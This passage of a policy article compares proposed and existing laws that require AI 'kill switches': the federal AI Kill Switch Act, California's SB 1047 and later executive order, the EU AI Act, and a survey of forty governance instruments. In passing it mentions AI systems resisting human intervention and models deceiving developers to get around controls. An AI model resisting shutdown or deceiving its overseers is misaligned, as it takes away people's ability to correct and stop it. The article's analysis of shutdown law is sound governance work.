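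The bill leaves much of the detail to later rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to issue them. The bill would cover a system if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would work out which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Ninety days is very little time for this, given how long the European standards bodies have spent on comparable questions.

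The bill is clearer about who gives the order. According to the sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

A company without the required capability could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A system that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for defying an order could be roughly fifteen times what the system earns. But a system with revenue above $7.3 billion a year earns more than $20 million a day, so its operator would be better off financially keeping it running and paying the fine.

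The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and one of the models was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. There is a good reason to exclude tests, since developers test dangerous abilities on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. A narrower exclusion could cover a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

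### The three texts compared

| | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, but not yet applicable | Vetoed in 2024 | In committee |
| Who must have the capability | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a very large model | Developer above the cost and revenue thresholds |
| What must halt | The system | Training, the model and its derivatives, where the developer controls them | Inference, access, a pattern of use, or the whole system |
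| How fast | Not specified | "Promptly" | Left to the rules |
| On whose command | The deployer's overseer | The developer | The developer, or DHS by order |
| Into what state | "Safe", not defined | Developer considers critical infrastructure | Weights and telemetry preserved |
| How tested | Provider documents the measures, with no set test | Third-party audit, with no set time to measure | Left to the rules |

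An engineer could start work on any of the three, since each identifies something to halt, but none sets a time limit that a tester could check.

The texts also differ in who gets the ability to stop the system. Under Article 14, the warehouse supervisor gets a stop button for her own robots. The two American bills give the model's developer a control that affects every customer at once. The chain's own gateway would still be the better place to stop the faulty juice orders, but neither American bill requires such a gateway.

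### Seven binding provisions among forty instruments

Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, which he defines broadly as an authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt. Only three of the seven target a system in operation: the AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four target a service or its use: Korea's newer AI law, two Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act.

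The total of 40 makes binding provisions look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. Counting them as one would leave 7 out of 28. Perez also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas law that lets the state suspend the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition.

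The table shows the main powers and duties he describes, apart from Article 14 and the deployer's duty to suspend use.

| Law | Who acts | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A system presents a risk and breaches the Act | The company must correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most |
| AI Act, Article 82 | National authority | A system complies but still presents a risk | The company must take all appropriate measures |
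| AI Act, Article 83 | National authority | A formal breach persists, such as a missing CE mark | The authority restricts, prohibits or recalls the system |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A general-purpose model calls for such action | The provider must restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The company or user must activate an emergency shutdown, unless it has good cause not to |
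| Korea, AI Act, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The company must end or correct the breach |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or state agencies | A serious incident | The system is corrected, suspended or recalled |
| China, generative AI measures, Article 21 | Regulators | A provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service is suspended |
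| China, human-like AI measures, Articles 24 and 30 | Provider or regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct | The service is limited or stopped |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider | A licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | The provider ends the licence within 96 hours |

The AI Act requires providers to build in a stop function, but no public authority may trigger it. National authorities can decide whether a product stays on the market, and a recall can include disabling a system already in use. Fifteen working days may be quick for a product recall, but the purchasing agent can do damage in minutes.

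Korea has nearly the reverse arrangement. The head of any central agency can order an emergency shutdown, but the minister can only recommend that companies install a way to carry it out. A company that had not installed one would presumably claim good cause for not complying with the order. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the government, with no dedicated institution behind it, could work in an emergency. Korea's newer law, in force since January 2026, mentions the shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

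Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to connecting the two. After a serious incident, developers and providers must apply technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system and must notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he surveyed. Its weakness is that a company that notices a danger before any serious incident has no duty under this article to stop the system. For systems already running when the law took effect, an authority can act on the risk of serious harm alone.

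California's AI Transparency Act contains the most exact of these duties. A provider that knows a licensee has disabled the labelling function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The trigger, the result and the deadline are clear enough to check. The duty is probably this exact because it concerns labels, and a legislature can describe a missing label in advance far more easily than a dangerous action.

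California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid companion chatbots from discouraging a distressed user from taking a break, but no state requires the operator to end the conversation.

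Perez finds no instrument that fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Machinery standards have required a deliberate reset for decades, so legislators have a model to copy for at least the rules on resuming operation.

### What developers have promised

Developers' own frameworks and commitments mostly provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or deployment. The four that Perez examined all do so: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Such a promise can keep a dangerous model from customers, but it does not specify how to halt one that they already use. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard does cover the possibility of halting or discontinuing a system. None of these documents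 has legal force.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they cannot determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Under the code, those risks include people losing the ability to shut a model down. However, each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The European Commission can require the same measures under Article 93, and a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

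In the United States, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 recommends four layers of internal controls and outside audits. Perez notes that the accord contains nothing about halting a system.

### California's second attempt

Two years after the veto, on 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It told the state's Government Operations Agency to assess, among other things, a mandatory "kill switch" for the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. An independent organisation would continually verify that the switch works. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

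The agency's recommendations were due on 16 November, and the governor released them two days later. Under two of them, summarized in his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models if needed, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down.

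A requirement to demonstrate the shutdown and verify it repeatedly would improve on SB 1047. Like an emergency stop, a shutdown that passes one test may still fail later, and a model provider's software changes far more often than a robot's wiring. Each new data centre or reseller could add a way to access the model that the old shutdown procedure does not cover.

The verifiers are not ready, as the order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to set the application requirements and criteria for independent verification organisations. Their independence is also in question, because a developer that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next time. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The recommendations suggest that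 the state consider assigning auditors to companies and have the power to revoke auditors' licences.

According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's own power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This lets the developer, which knows its system better, act first. But it adds a step before an "immediate" shutdown, because officials have to establish that the company has refused. The company would still have to carry out the order, unless the state obtained some control over the servers.

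To use this emergency power, officials also have to know that something is wrong. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill keeps the 15-day deadline, which is long for an emergency.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

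### Where the federal bill stands

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will be well placed to reintroduce it when they take control of the House.

It also competes with other proposals. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post from the governance website Bureau of AI, describes an outline, released on 19 November, for a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California might then have been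 able to order a shutdown but not to require an audit of the shutdown mechanism. Under a revised summary, states could keep more protective laws, but the bill's sponsors have not yet published the revised text.

### The arguments for and against a mandate

Lieu argues for his bill by saying that powerful AI systems can behave dangerously or resist human intervention, so they need a working off switch and the government needs clear authority to use it. Moran presents the bill as compatible with progress, arguing that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

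Perez's survey supports Steinhauser's point for the United States. The incidents of summer 2026 support the case for clear authority more than the case for requiring a switch. OpenAI could already stop its agents in July but decided to do so too late. The government's June order had to rely on an export control.

Klaassen and Frazier object that kill-switch proposals leave authority, scope and justification unclear, which is only partly true of the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill specifies who may give the order and sets out four things a developer must be able to do, but it is much less clear about when an order is justified. Roll Call describes the bill as covering "certain emergency situations", including a loss of control, with CISA to define the incidents.

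Bureau of AI makes the same criticism of California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", calling both standards of judgement rather than measurements. Some judgement is unavoidable, but a law can limit what officials may do on weak evidence. It could let them order a 24-hour slowdown on reasonable suspicion but require a documented finding and prompt court review for a complete shutdown.

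An order that halts a widely used model also harms companies that have done nothing wrong, because every business that depends on the model loses the service, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Bureau of AI advises companies to document what would break if they had to disable a system, and to rehearse disabling it. Requiring developers to tell customers in advance how a shutdown would proceed could help.

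### A clause an engineer could build to

A law or technical rule could answer the five questions in a few sentences. For the provider of a large model, it might read like this:

- Within 60 seconds of a signed command from an authorised person, every server that the provider controls stops producing output from the named model.
- The model stays stopped through any restart until two authorised people sign a release.
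- The provider preserves the weights and the previous 90 days of logs.
- Four times a year, an independent verifier triggers the stop without warning and publishes the time it took.

An engineer could build all of this, but a complete test would cut off every customer, so the verifier would probably halt one data centre at a time. Nobody would then know whether all the data centres could stop together until a full stop was needed.

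The figures are illustrative, and 60 seconds may be too slow for a model that trades shares and too abrupt for one that schedules a water company's pumps. A regulator could set different times for different uses, or require providers to offer critical customers a reduced service while they switch to an alternative. The clause also does not specify who should be authorised to issue a command or what would justify one.

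It covers only one of the places where someone can stop an agent. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop the agent at every one of them, emergency powers over infrastructure companies, and access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. He would also add safeguards for when the stop fails. For the purchasing agent, this would mean separate clauses for the model's developer, the cloud company and the supermarket chain, and a rule about which of them acts first.
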